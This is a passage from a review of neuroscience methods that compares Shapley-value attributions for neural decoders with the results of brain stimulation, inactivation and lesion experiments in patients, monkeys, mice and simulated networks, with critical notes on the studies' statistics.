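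We can't be sure that stimulation caused the recoveries either, because the trial had no sham group. *Cortical signatures of sleep are altered following effective deep brain stimulation*, which uses data from the same trial, notes that some improvement began after surgery but before the stimulators were turned on. According to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, the first large multicentre trial of stimulation at this site missed its primary endpoint.

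For one week of the trial, the researchers also stopped stimulation without telling the patients, and recorded daily. Those recordings could help show whether the biomarker depends on recent stimulation. If the biomarker stayed low all week while the patients remained well, a short-term effect of the current would be an unlikely explanation for its low level.

Replication would help even more. Martinez-Nunez, Rozell and colleagues (2025), who include several of the original researchers, write in *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that the biomarker generalises to new patients, but they describe the replication as unpublished. No replication seems to have been published by late 2026.

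### Predicting what stimulation will do

A model can also predict the effect of a current before anyone applies it. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist et al., 2025) tested such predictions in two macaques with electrode arrays in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to complex objects such as faces.

The researchers used the monkeys' responses to 4,000 images to fit a linear decoder that converts activity in this region into the settings of an image generator. They then raised or lowered the activity value for one electrode in the decoder's input by up to five standard deviations, leaving the others unchanged. This produced a sequence of seven images for each electrode. In the task, a monkey saw an image and chose between the two ends of the sequence. On some trials, the researchers stimulated the electrode to bias that choice.

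The paper doesn't use Shapley values, but its decoder is linear, so each image sequence shows what interventional Shapley values would attribute to one electrode. If stimulating that electrode shifts the monkey's choices along the same sequence, then the attribution resembles the effect that activity at that site has on perception.

A separate neural network, with units arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex, helped the researchers choose which electrodes and sequences to test. They matched places on the sheet to real electrodes and simulated the activity that a current would add at distance $d$:

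$$\Delta r(d)=\min(r_{\text{base}}+\gamma f,\;r_{\max})\,e^{-d/\lambda(I)}.$$

Here $r_{\text{base}}$ is the normal firing rate, $f$ is the pulse frequency, $\gamma$ converts frequency into extra firing, and $r_{\max}$ caps the result at 200 spikes per second. The distance $\lambda$ grows with the current $I$. In this model, a stronger current affects more of the neurons around the electrode but doesn't increase the firing of those right at it.

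In the first experiment, the predicted shifts in choice correlated with the observed ones at 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. On average, however, stimulation did not significantly move choices in the intended direction. The second experiment allowed more candidate sites but used only one monkey, because the other's recordings had deteriorated. This time the average shift was significant (*p* = 0.043), but the correlation was only 0.09.

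These results are less contradictory than they look. Judging from the reported *p*-values, the first experiment included about 15 tests in one monkey and 19 in the other, and the second experiment included roughly a dozen. With so few tests, a correlation of 0.09 doesn't rule out a true value above 0.5. A bigger problem, which Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not test randomly chosen electrodes and images, so we can't tell how much the model's choices contributed to the shift.

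### One site, different effects

Surgeons often stimulate the cortex of awake patients who are naming pictures, and try to spare the sites where the current causes errors. They usually treat a site without errors as uninvolved in the task. Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026), in *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*, challenge this practice with data from 19 patients. The patients made errors on 14.1% of 867 trials with stimulation and 7.7% of 1,369 trials without it. The researchers also note that stimulating the same region in the same patient during the same task may cause an error on some trials but not others.

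Timing explains some of this variation. Among correct answers, stimulating the posterior temporal and lower parietal areas, which help to find a word and its meaning, caused the longest delays when it began early relative to the picture, while stimulating the areas that control speech movements did so when it began later. In a separate group of 11 patients with implanted electrodes, activity also tended to peak later in the areas most sensitive to late stimulation. A site can therefore seem uninvolved because it was stimulated at the wrong time.

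Stronger currents caused more errors and slower answers. The results for duration are harder to interpret. Each extra 100 milliseconds of stimulation was associated with a delay of about 100 milliseconds in some speech areas but only 21 in the left posterior middle temporal gyrus. Belkhir and colleagues infer that the speech areas are bottlenecks, while other regions can compensate for a disturbance in the temporal lobe. But their main analysis of speed included only trials in which the patient began to answer before the current stopped, and current delivered after an answer began can't have delayed it. If surgeons sometimes waited for the answer before switching off the current, slow answers would have prolonged the stimulation rather than resulted from it.

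The effects of stimulation also spread beyond the stimulated site. Patients took longer to answer correctly when that site was close to one where stimulation had made them answer wrongly. They also took longer when brain scans suggested strong fibre connections between the two sites, and within patients these connections predicted the delay better than distance did. An error caused by stimulating under contact 12 may therefore depend on tissue several centimetres away.

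### Comparing a decoder with a stimulation map

If a speech decoder's SHAP ranking of contacts disagrees with a surgeon's map of where stimulation disrupts speech, the SHAP values may still be correct for the decoder. A high-scoring contact where stimulation causes no errors might record the sound of the patient's own voice, which the decoder can use although the patient doesn't need it to speak. A low-scoring contact where stimulation stops speech might record the same signal as a neighbouring contact, so the decoder can work without it.

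The map may also contain mistakes. If each stimulation at a site has a 14% chance of causing an error, three stimulations will produce no errors 64% of the time. Assuming that every site without errors contributes nothing would penalise an attribution for crediting sites that do contribute to speech. Measuring delays as well as errors, and varying the timing of the current, would make the map more informative.

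Psychiatric trials may soon allow a similar comparison for symptoms. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a trial in which surgeons implanted up to 15 temporary electrodes in each of 12 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the first four, stimulation produced repeatable clinical responses, but the site with the strongest response differed from person to person. The researchers also applied a machine learning model to recordings paired with symptom ratings. They could compare the model's attributions with each patient's stimulation results. A match would suggest that symptoms are easiest to decode where stimulation relieves them, which would be useful for treatment, but it wouldn't establish that the attributions were faithful.

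### Artefacts and unfamiliar recordings

A stimulator's current also produces a voltage at the recording contacts, and this artefact can be much larger than the LFP. Steele and colleagues avoided it by ignoring the first 10 milliseconds after each pulse, which worked because the signal from the leg took longer than that to reach the spinal cord. But when the current enters the brain beside the recording contact, the artefact and the response can overlap.

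Alagapan and colleagues recorded the difference between the contacts on either side of the stimulating one, so that an artefact reaching both equally would cancel out. They still discarded every recording made with the current on. Filtering by frequency may not remove the artefact. Their stimulator delivered 130 pulses per second, which can produce an artefact at three times that frequency, 390 Hz. If the recorder's filters let any of it through, sampling 422 times per second would make it appear at 32 Hz, inside the gamma band used by the decoder.

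A decoder trained to distinguish stimulation from sham might rely on such an artefact. Faithful SHAP values would then attribute the decoder's output to the contacts and bands where the artefact was strongest, and we would learn nothing from them about the brain's response.

Even without an artefact, stimulation can produce recordings unlike any in the training data. The spinal experiment shows how much this can matter, although there the researchers only changed the strength of pulses to the leg:

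| Current, relative to the level that moves a muscle | Decoder trained at 120% | New decoder trained at the same current |
|---|---|---|
| 120% | 90.9% | – |
| 100% | 65.0% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 46.0% | 64.5% |

At 80%, the original decoder lost 45 percentage points, and retraining recovered about 18 of them. The information needed to recover those 18 points was therefore still in the responses, and the original decoder lost them because its boundaries were in the wrong place for weaker signals.

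Direct stimulation of the brain may produce recordings further from a decoder's training data, because it can make many neurons fire together in ways they normally don't. A sharp change in the output may then be weak evidence of how much the decoder relies on the stimulated contact in ordinary use. Training on trials that include stimulation at many different contacts would add such recordings to the training data, but it would produce a different decoder from the original.

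Suppose we have such a decoder and a clean pair of recordings, one with stimulation and one without. If we use the unstimulated recording as the baseline, the Shapley values for the stimulated one will add up exactly to the change in the decoder's output. The efficiency axiom guarantees this however many contacts the current affected, so the match is not evidence that the Shapley values divide the change correctly among the contacts. To test that, we would have to copy signals from the stimulated recording into the unstimulated one, a few contacts at a time, and rerun the decoder. The stimulation would supply realistic signals, but we would still be checking the Shapley values by changing the decoder's input on a computer.

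## Inactivation experiments and natural lesions

In several experiments, researchers showed that neurons in a region predicted an animal's choices, then silenced the region and found that the animal chose as well as before. A decoder could rely heavily on such a region, and a faithful attribution would then credit the region even though the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

Many of these experiments describe neurons by their choice probability. To calculate it, a researcher takes trials with the same stimulus and sorts them by the animal's choice. The choice probability is the chance that the neuron was more active on a random trial with its preferred choice than on a random trial with the other choice. It is an AUROC, so 0.5 means no association. Because the stimulus doesn't vary, a higher value means that the neuron carries information about the choice itself.

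### Strong signals in dispensable tissue

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared two brain areas in two macaques. The middle temporal area (MT) responds to visual motion. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), activity ramps up or down as evidence accumulates for one choice or the other. The monkeys watched a moving pattern for about a second and reported its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from both areas, then injected muscimol into one area at a time to silence its neurons. They confirmed the silencing with an electrode array 1 mm from the needle.

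| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

When the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons don't cover, performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. The LIP injections also had an effect, but in a different task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the injection 8.9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. A failed injection therefore can't explain why their motion judgements stayed the same.

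A decoder trained to predict the choice from neurons in both MT and LIP would probably rely more on LIP. A faithful attribution would then rank LIP above MT, even though silencing MT affects the choice far more than silencing LIP does.

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, found a similar mismatch over a much larger area. Their mice saw a striped pattern on one side or both and turned a wheel to bring the higher-contrast pattern to the centre. If no pattern appeared, they had to hold the wheel still. The researchers used calcium imaging to record from the upper surface of the cortex in nine mice. By 25 milliseconds before a movement, they could use activity in most of the imaged cortex to decode whether the mouse was about to move. Only visual cortex and the secondary motor area, near the front of the brain, carried information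 about the patterns.

The researchers then used light to silence one of 52 sites, chosen at random on each trial. When both patterns had the same contrast, silencing visual cortex biased choices away from the opposite side by 35%, and silencing the secondary motor area did so by 22%. Signals about upcoming movement were strongest in primary motor and somatosensory cortex, but silencing those areas did not make the mice less likely to move, even at nearly three times the laser power. Silencing primary motor cortex did reduce the wheel's peak speed by 21%.

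Information and necessity did coincide for the patterns. The more accurately the researchers could decode a pattern from a site, the more silencing that site biased the mouse's choices. Brief pulses of light to visual cortex impaired performance up to about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and pulses to the secondary motor area did so from 52 to 174 milliseconds. The timing also matched, since each window ended at about the time the area carried the most information about the pattern. So an area's information can be a good guide to its necessity, but someone with only the recordings could not have known that this would hold for the patterns and not for the movement.

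### How a neuron can predict a choice it doesn't influence

Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, give a formula that explains such results. They assume that the brain estimates the stimulus by adding up the activity of many neurons, each with its own weight, and bases the choice on the total. The weights form a vector $w$, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the neurons' activity varies and covaries when the stimulus stays the same. The choice correlation of neuron $k$, a close relative of its choice probability, is the correlation between its activity and the brain's estimate:

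$$C_k=\frac{(\Sigma w)_k}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{kk}\;w^\top\Sigma\,w}}.$$

The numerator is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's weight times its covariance with neuron $k$. A neuron with a weight of zero can therefore have a high choice correlation if it varies together with neurons that the brain uses.

Suppose the brain makes a choice by adding up the responses of 100 neurons, with equal weights and independent noise of equal size. Each neuron has a choice correlation of only 0.1 because it contributes so little to the total. Now suppose that a neuron in another area receives a copy of the total but has no influence on the choice. Its weight is zero and its choice correlation is 1. Silencing it would not affect the choice, while silencing the 100 neurons would make the choice impossible. MT and LIP may differ in roughly this way, although we can't determine from the formula whether they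 do.

The numerator is also the main part of Haufe's activation pattern, with the brain's readout in place of a trained decoder. Like that pattern, the choice correlation could therefore be zero for a neuron that the brain used only to cancel noise, as the decoder used electrode 2 in the two-electrode example.

### Choice signals in the local field potential

These experiments used the activity of neurons, whereas decoders for human patients mostly use the LFP. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) calculated choice probability from LFP power in four macaques, before and after silencing the tissue around the electrodes. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots during recordings from MT. The other two judged whether a noisy pattern was circular or radial during recordings from V4, a visual area that responds to shapes.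 The probe had 16 contacts and a fine tube for injecting muscimol, so the same contacts could record before and after the injection. The analysis covers eight sessions in MT and six in V4.

Muscimol stopped all detectable firing at the contacts and made the monkeys worse at both tasks, so they needed the tissue to perform normally. The LFP persisted, but the power of its response to the stimulus fell by 76% on average, with no consistent difference between frequencies. The remaining response presumably came from currents produced by input from other areas.

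Hou and colleagues reasoned that a choice signal that disappears when neurons stop firing may have been helping to produce the choice, while one that persists can't be influencing the choice through the silenced neurons. They measured power from 50 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, before the monkeys saw the targets. Muscimol made the tasks harder, so for the comparison they used stronger stimuli after the injection than before it, which kept the monkeys' accuracy about the same.

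| Band | Recording | Choice probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | MT | 0.509 | 0.499 |
| | V4 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | MT | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| | V4 | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| Alpha and beta (5–30 Hz) | MT, monkey Y | 0.521 | 0.493 |
| | MT, monkey C | 0.494 | 0.492 |
| | V4, monkey A | 0.543 | 0.532 |
| | V4, monkey L | 0.506 | 0.491 |

In high gamma, the choice signal fell to about chance in both areas. Hou and colleagues interpret this signal as sensory evidence being sent to the areas that make the decision. In low gamma, the choice signal hardly changed, so they attribute it to input from elsewhere, which could be feedback from areas that form the decision or noise shared with other visual areas that contribute to the decision.

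The alpha and beta results differed from monkey to monkey, and part of the signal seems to come from the previous trial. Even before the stimulus appeared, choice probability in these bands was higher after unrewarded trials than after rewarded ones in three of the four monkeys (0.533 versus 0.513 in monkey Y). A decoder could use such a signal to predict the next choice, although it is unrelated to the upcoming stimulus.

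Timing alone would not have separated these components. Before the injection, the choice signals emerged after about 101 milliseconds in high gamma, 110 in low gamma and 116 in alpha and beta, and the differences were not significant.

### How strong is the evidence from the LFP?

The choice probabilities are all close to 0.5, and the way Hou and colleagues calculated them makes them hard to interpret. Choice probability normally measures whether a signal is stronger before one choice than before the other. According to their methods section, they subtracted the median power separately for each choice and divided by the spread for that choice, which removes any such difference. They tested the procedure on simulated signals that were 100 times larger for one choice than for the other. They took the resulting choice probability of 0.5 as a sign that the procedure worked, although an ordinary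 choice probability would have been close to 1.

The procedure can still detect a difference in the shape of the two distributions, such as a few trials with unusually high power before one choice, and that difference could be a real signal. But a value of 0.532 in V4 doesn't mean that high-gamma power was generally higher before the preferred choice, although the paper says it does.

The *p*-values are too small as well. The paper reports *p* < 0.001 for the high-gamma signal in each area before the injection, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The smallest value this test can give is about 0.008 with eight sessions and about 0.03 with six. The samples in the test must therefore have been something more numerous than sessions, such as separate frequencies or contacts. Neighbouring frequencies and contacts reflect much of the same activity, so they don't provide independent evidence. A different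 analysis, which allowed for differences between the monkeys, tested whether the injection's effect on high gamma varied across stages of the trial, and gave *p* = 0.049.

The difference between the bands is also uncertain. Pooled over all four monkeys, choice probability fell by 0.020 in high gamma and by 0.005 in low gamma. Only one of these falls was significant, but that doesn't establish that they differ. If we treat the paper's standard errors as independent, the difference of 0.015 has a standard error of about 0.012, so it could easily be due to chance.

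If the pattern is real, the loss of the high-gamma signal would show that the signal depended on local firing, but not that it helped produce the choice. Another area could have made the decision and sent a copy back to V4, which made V4 neurons fire and raised high-gamma power. Muscimol would abolish that signal too. The monkeys' poorer performance shows that they needed the tissue, but not which part of its activity they used.

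The persistence of low gamma is better evidence, because silent neurons can't pass a signal on. But it only shows that the signal doesn't depend on local firing. The areas that send it might help produce the choice, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

They also trained separate linear decoders on high-gamma power recorded before and after the injection to identify the stimulus. Accuracy in V4 was 62.6% before and 61.6% after, where chance is 50%. A decoder could therefore read the stimulus from the tissue about as well as before, even though the tissue could no longer influence the monkey's choice by firing. In MT, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 51.9%. The researchers consider these comparable because the change was not significant, but 51.9% is hardly above chance.

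Another analysis is close to an attribution. The researchers trained a decoder to predict the stimulus from power at all frequencies from 5 to 150 Hz, then added up its squared weights in each band. Before the injection, high gamma had 62% of the total and low gamma had 23%, and they conclude that information about the stimulus is concentrated in high gamma. Most of the gap between the bands comes from their widths. High gamma covers 80 of the 145 Hz, so equal weights at every frequency would have given it 55% of the total and low gamma 28%. Large weights may also belong to inputs that only cancel noise, as in the two-electrode example.

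### Somatosensory cortex and the superior colliculus

Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, recorded from one brain region while silencing another. Their mice licked one spout to report feeling a deflection of a whisker on the right side of the face, and another to report feeling none. Signals from that whisker reach the left somatosensory cortex and the left superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct movements towards things an animal senses. Some of the signals to the colliculus bypass the cortex.

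Silencing the left somatosensory cortex with light made the mice say "yes" less often, as one would expect if they had lost some sensation. But silencing the right made them say "yes" more often, even when the whisker had not moved. Silencing both sides had no significant effect on bias or detection threshold, although it slightly reduced sensitivity. Nam and colleagues conclude that silencing one side mainly upsets the balance between the two halves of the brain, which changes how readily a mouse says "yes".

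A researcher who silenced only the left side would have concluded that it was necessary for detecting the touch, but the mice did almost as well with both sides silenced at once. The effect of losing a region depends on what else is missing, which is one reason to study combined lesions.

The researchers recorded from 423 neurons in the left somatosensory cortex and 778 in the left colliculus. With equal numbers of neurons, decoders predicted the mouse's choice with 78.4% accuracy from the cortex and 79.3% from the colliculus, so one could not tell from accuracy that the two regions played different roles. The researchers then trained decoders on normal trials and ran them, without retraining, on trials with the left cortex silenced. All the trials in this comparison had either no touch or one just strong enough to detect.

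| Decoder | Normal trials | Left cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus, from cortex | 88.9% | 49.9% |
| Stimulus, from colliculus | 84.4% | 64.2% |
| Choice, from cortex | 71.7% | 50.7% |
| Choice, from colliculus | 76.3% | 79.9% |

The cortical decoders' accuracy fell to chance, unsurprisingly, since the light had suppressed 93% of baseline firing in the cortex. Activity in the colliculus lost much of its information about the touch but still predicted the mouse's choices, so it reflected whatever was guiding them during silencing.

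The researchers destroyed part of the left colliculus in six mice to test whether it was responsible for the effect. Silencing the left cortex then no longer made the mice worse at detecting the touch. This supports the idea that the cortex acts through the colliculus. However, the lesion had already impaired detection badly, so the mice had less room to get worse.

### Why a lack of effect is ambiguous

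The formula for choice correlation showed that neurons with no weight can give a strong signal. Conversely, silencing neurons with a large weight may not affect performance.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues applied their theory to macaques that judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) had stronger choice correlations than neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd). Yet silencing MSTd impaired the monkeys' judgements, while silencing VIP did not. The simplest interpretation is that the brain ignores VIP in this task.

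The researchers found two explanations that fit the data about equally well. Which one is right depends on how noise in the two areas is correlated, which they did not know. Under one assumption about the correlation, the brain gives MSTd 14 times as much weight as VIP, so losing VIP hardly matters. Under the other, the brain gives MSTd 0.8 times as much weight as VIP.

A calculation shows that the second explanation is possible. In that version of the model, the estimate from MSTd has a variance of 15, the estimate from VIP has a variance of 45, and their errors are independent. The MSTd and VIP weights have a ratio of 0.8 and add up to 1, so they are 0.44 and 0.56. If we silence one area, the brain uses only the other. The threshold, which is the smallest difference in heading that the monkey can reliably detect, is the square root of the variance.

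| Areas in use | Variance of the estimate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $0.44^2\times15+0.56^2\times45\approx17$ | 4.1° |
| MSTd only (VIP silenced) | 15 | 3.9° |
| VIP only (MSTd silenced) | 45 | 6.7° |

VIP contributes more than half of the estimate but also most of its noise. The best weights would be 0.75 for MSTd and 0.25 for VIP. When VIP is lost, the brain loses some information but also stops weighting the two regions poorly, and these effects nearly cancel out. So a null result from inactivation does not show that the brain gives a region no weight. A decoder can likewise keep its accuracy after losing an input it relied on.

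Other tissue may also take over. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, studied LIP in four macaques. Two judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes had come first. The researchers mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced as much of that region as they could on one side of the brain. They estimate that they silenced about 1.5 times the volume Katz and colleagues did.

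In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often than before. Within a session, this bias usually shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared after 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. A researcher who averaged over long sessions late in the experiment could have missed the bias.

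The compensation was specific to the trained task. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side, so the silencing had not worn off.

This doesn't fully explain the earlier null result. Katz and colleagues looked for a gradual recovery within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections spared enough neurons for the monkeys to compensate sooner, and that the highly visible motion in the earlier experiment may have given them less reason to accumulate evidence. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them. The two studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias towards one side but inconsistent effects on the monkeys' sensitivity to the evidence.

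The answer also depends on the task. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, let two macaques choose freely between two equally rewarded targets. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by 23–36% when the monkeys responded with their eyes, but by only 11–12% when they used a hand. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes a later experiment in which silencing LIP did impair monkeys' decisions about visual patterns. "LIP is necessary for decisions" is therefore too vague to check an attribution against. It would have to specify the task, the response and how long the tissue had been silent.

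When two regions can do the same job, silencing either one may reveal little. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can both trigger eye movements. Permanent damage to one of them gives an animal only temporary difficulty moving its eyes, but losing both causes lasting difficulty.

### Deficits that start somewhere else

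A clear deficit can be misleading too. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) describes experiments by Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard. Briefly silencing motor cortex in rats severely disrupted a movement they had learned, and silencing a region called Nif in songbirds similarly disrupted their courtship song. But after permanent lesions of the same regions, both skills came back without retraining.

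If the skill returns while the tissue is still missing, the tissue can't be essential to it. In the songbirds, the researchers traced the problem to HVC, another region that controls song and receives input from Nif. Suddenly silencing Nif disturbed activity in HVC. After a permanent lesion of Nif, both HVC activity and the song returned to normal within days. The temporary deficit showed that the sudden loss of input disrupted HVC, not that the song depends on what Nif normally contributes.

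Anatomy is a poor guide to how far such disturbances spread. According to *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, silencing the thalamus makes activity in the cortex collapse almost at once. But silencing one side of a motor area in mice has little effect on the other side, although many fibres connect the two. The paper notes that researchers rarely measure these indirect effects. Nam and colleagues did, by recording from the colliculus while silencing the cortex.

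The silenced area may also be the wrong size. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on hearing, warns that silencing beyond the edge of a region can exaggerate the region's importance. Sparing a small part of the region can understate its importance, because the surviving neurons may be enough for the task.

These problems would affect any comparison with an attribution. Suppose SHAP assigns almost no credit to the contacts in Nif when it explains a decoder of song, and silencing Nif stops the song. We might conclude that SHAP had missed an important region, even though the decoder could have decoded the song without those contacts and the bird could have sung without Nif.

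### A tumour in the motor tract

Disease sometimes damages brain tissue that no experimenter would be allowed to damage in a person. *Causally validated phase-amplitude coupling enables high-fidelity motor decoding* (2026) includes one such case. The study uses recordings from the surface of the brain made while people imagined moving. Most decoders of imagined movement use the fall in power that accompanies it. Adding a measure of coupling, meaning how closely bursts of high gamma follow the rhythm of slower beta waves, made the study's decoders more accurate.

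In one patient, a tumour had grown into the motor tract, the bundle of fibres that carries commands from the cortex towards the muscles. Power still fell as usual, but the coupling had disappeared and decoding was no better than chance. The researchers present this as causal proof that the coupling is a real signal for movement and not a by-product of the calculation.

It is better to treat the result as a case report, because a tumour can change the recorded signals in many ways, through swelling, seizures or medication, and there is no recording of the same patient without it. The result is also odd, because a decoder with access to power should have stayed above chance if the fall in power was still present and a decoder can normally use that fall to detect imagined movement. Either this patient's decoder used only the coupling, or the tumour had also removed other useful information.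 Either way, the result doesn't show how much credit the coupling should receive in another person's decoder.

### From silencing to a test of an attribution

None of these experiments assigned Shapley values to a decoder's inputs and then silenced sites according to their scores. The mouse experiment by Zatka-Haas and colleagues came closest. They built a model that predicts the mouse's choice from activity in visual cortex ($V$) and the secondary motor area ($M$), on the left ($L$) and right ($R$) sides of the brain. The evidence for a left choice is

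$$Z_L=\alpha_L+v_cV_R+v_iV_L+m_cM_R+m_iM_L,$$

with a matching formula for $Z_R$. The constant $\alpha_L$ and the four weights come from fitting the model to the imaging data. The probability of a left choice, divided by the probability of holding still, is $e^{Z_L}$.

The researchers fitted the model without data from the silencing experiments. They then set one area's activity to zero in the model to predict what a mouse would do with that area silenced. The model predicted that silencing either area would make mice miss more patterns, but that only silencing visual cortex would make them turn the wheel the wrong way more often. In new silencing experiments, the mice behaved much as predicted.

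This effectively tests Shapley values, although the researchers did not describe it that way. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value of $V_R$ is $v_cV_R$, the amount by which $Z_L$ falls when the model loses that area. Here, the decoder's scores helped predict the effects of silencing tissue in a living animal.

However, the successful prediction depended on the researchers choosing the model's inputs after they had learned that silencing mattered only in these two areas. Primary motor cortex carried the strongest signal about whether the mouse would move. If the model had included that signal, it would probably have received a large weight, and setting it to zero would have produced the wrong prediction that the mice would stop moving. The Shapley values would have been just as faithful to that model.

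Intracranial decoders pose a further difficulty because silencing the tissue doesn't switch off the contact. In the monkeys, the LFP kept about a quarter of its power after muscimol. Suppose a linear decoder uses the natural logarithm of power, and a drug reduces power by 76% at every contact and frequency. Each input then falls by 1.43, and the decoder's output shifts on every trial by −1.43 times the sum of its weights. If that sum is far from zero, the decoder may give the same answer every time, even though the trial-to-trial differences it normally uses are unchanged. If the sum is zero, the output doesn't change, however much the decoder relies on those contacts.

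## Shapley values computed from lesions

Silencing one region at a time can't reveal a region's contribution if another region can take over its work. To detect it, researchers can lesion regions in combination and use the Shapley formula to turn the results into one score per region. The players are then pieces of tissue instead of a decoder's inputs, and the total divided among them is the animal's or network's performance on a task. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced this method as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, and demonstrated it on a simulated nervous system and on data from experiments that silenced tissue reversibly.

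### From combined lesions to a score

With four regions, A to D, the method works like this:

1. Choose a measure of performance, such as the share of trials the animal gets right.
2. Put the regions in a random order, say C, A, D, B.
3. Measure performance with all four regions lesioned, then with only C intact, then with C and A intact, and so on until nothing is lesioned.
4. Credit each region with the change when it joins. In this order, A gets the performance with C and A intact minus the performance with only C intact.
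5. Repeat with other orders and average each region's credits.

If we include every possible order, the averages are exactly the Shapley values.

When there are many regions, researchers sample the orders, as they do for a decoder's inputs. Sampling seems to add little error. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025) applied MSA to a simulated brain network, and 1,000 orders gave almost the same result as 10,000.

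### Either region or both

Suppose a rat can do one task as long as region A or region B is intact, and can do another task only if both are. Performance is 1 if the rat succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| | Either region suffices | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with neither region | 0 | 0 |
| Performance with one region | 1 | 0 |
| Performance with both | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of losing A alone | 0 | 1 |
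| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first task, A adds 1 if it joins before B and 0 if it joins after. In the second, A adds 0 if it joins before B and 1 if it joins after. A's average is 0.5 in both tasks, and so is B's.

In the first task, single lesions make both regions look irrelevant, as single ablations did for the two contacts in the seizure alarm. In the second task, each lesion alone lowers performance by 1, so the losses add up to 2, even though performance can fall by only 1 in total.

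The Shapley values add up correctly but are the same for both tasks. A surgeon deciding whether to remove A would learn little from its value of 0.5, since the operation would be harmless in the first case and disastrous in the second. The surgeon could learn which to expect from the effect of lesioning A alone.

An extension of MSA recovers the difference by measuring the interaction between two regions. It takes the Shapley value of the pair, treated as one player, and subtracts each region's value when the other is lesioned:

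$$I_{AB}=\phi_{AB}-\phi_{A\,\mid\,B\text{ lesioned}}-\phi_{B\,\mid\,A\text{ lesioned}}.$$

In the first task this is $1-1-1=-1$, so the regions overlap. In the second it is $1-0-0=1$, so they depend on each other.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) includes a graded version of the first task. Its toy network has inputs $a$ and $b$ and outputs $a+b-ab$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and either input alone would have produced it. The Shapley value of $a$ is $a-ab/2$, which is 0.5 in this case.

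In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues also found a neuron that was strongly active for images of a 3 but contributed little to the network's score for "3". Among the 16,384 pathways leading onward from that neuron, some raised the score and others lowered it, and their effects nearly cancelled out. The study traced the pathways with gradients, not lesions, but a Shapley value for the whole neuron would also hide this cancellation.

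### A microprocessor and a game of Space Invaders

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested single lesions on a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, so a neuroscientist might conclude that some transistors are specific to a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

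Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game. Combined lesions wouldn't solve this problem. A transistor's Shapley value would still measure its contribution to starting Donkey Kong, and nobody could infer from it that the transistor was part of an adder. Jonas and Kording suggest testing simpler behaviour, for instance by making the chip repeat one calculation.

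Their experiment nevertheless prompted *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022), which compared single and combined lesions in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections. An evolutionary algorithm had shaped the network's wiring to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

The researchers first lesioned one element at a time. To lesion a neuron, they cut all its connections. Removing neuron 0 did little damage, but cutting only its connection to itself, one of its 11 connections, did more damage than any other single lesion. They then used MSA with 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 combinations of lesions. MSA ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and traced its importance to the self-connection. It also gave a negative score to the connection from neuron −4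 to neuron 0, although cutting that connection alone had made no particular difference.

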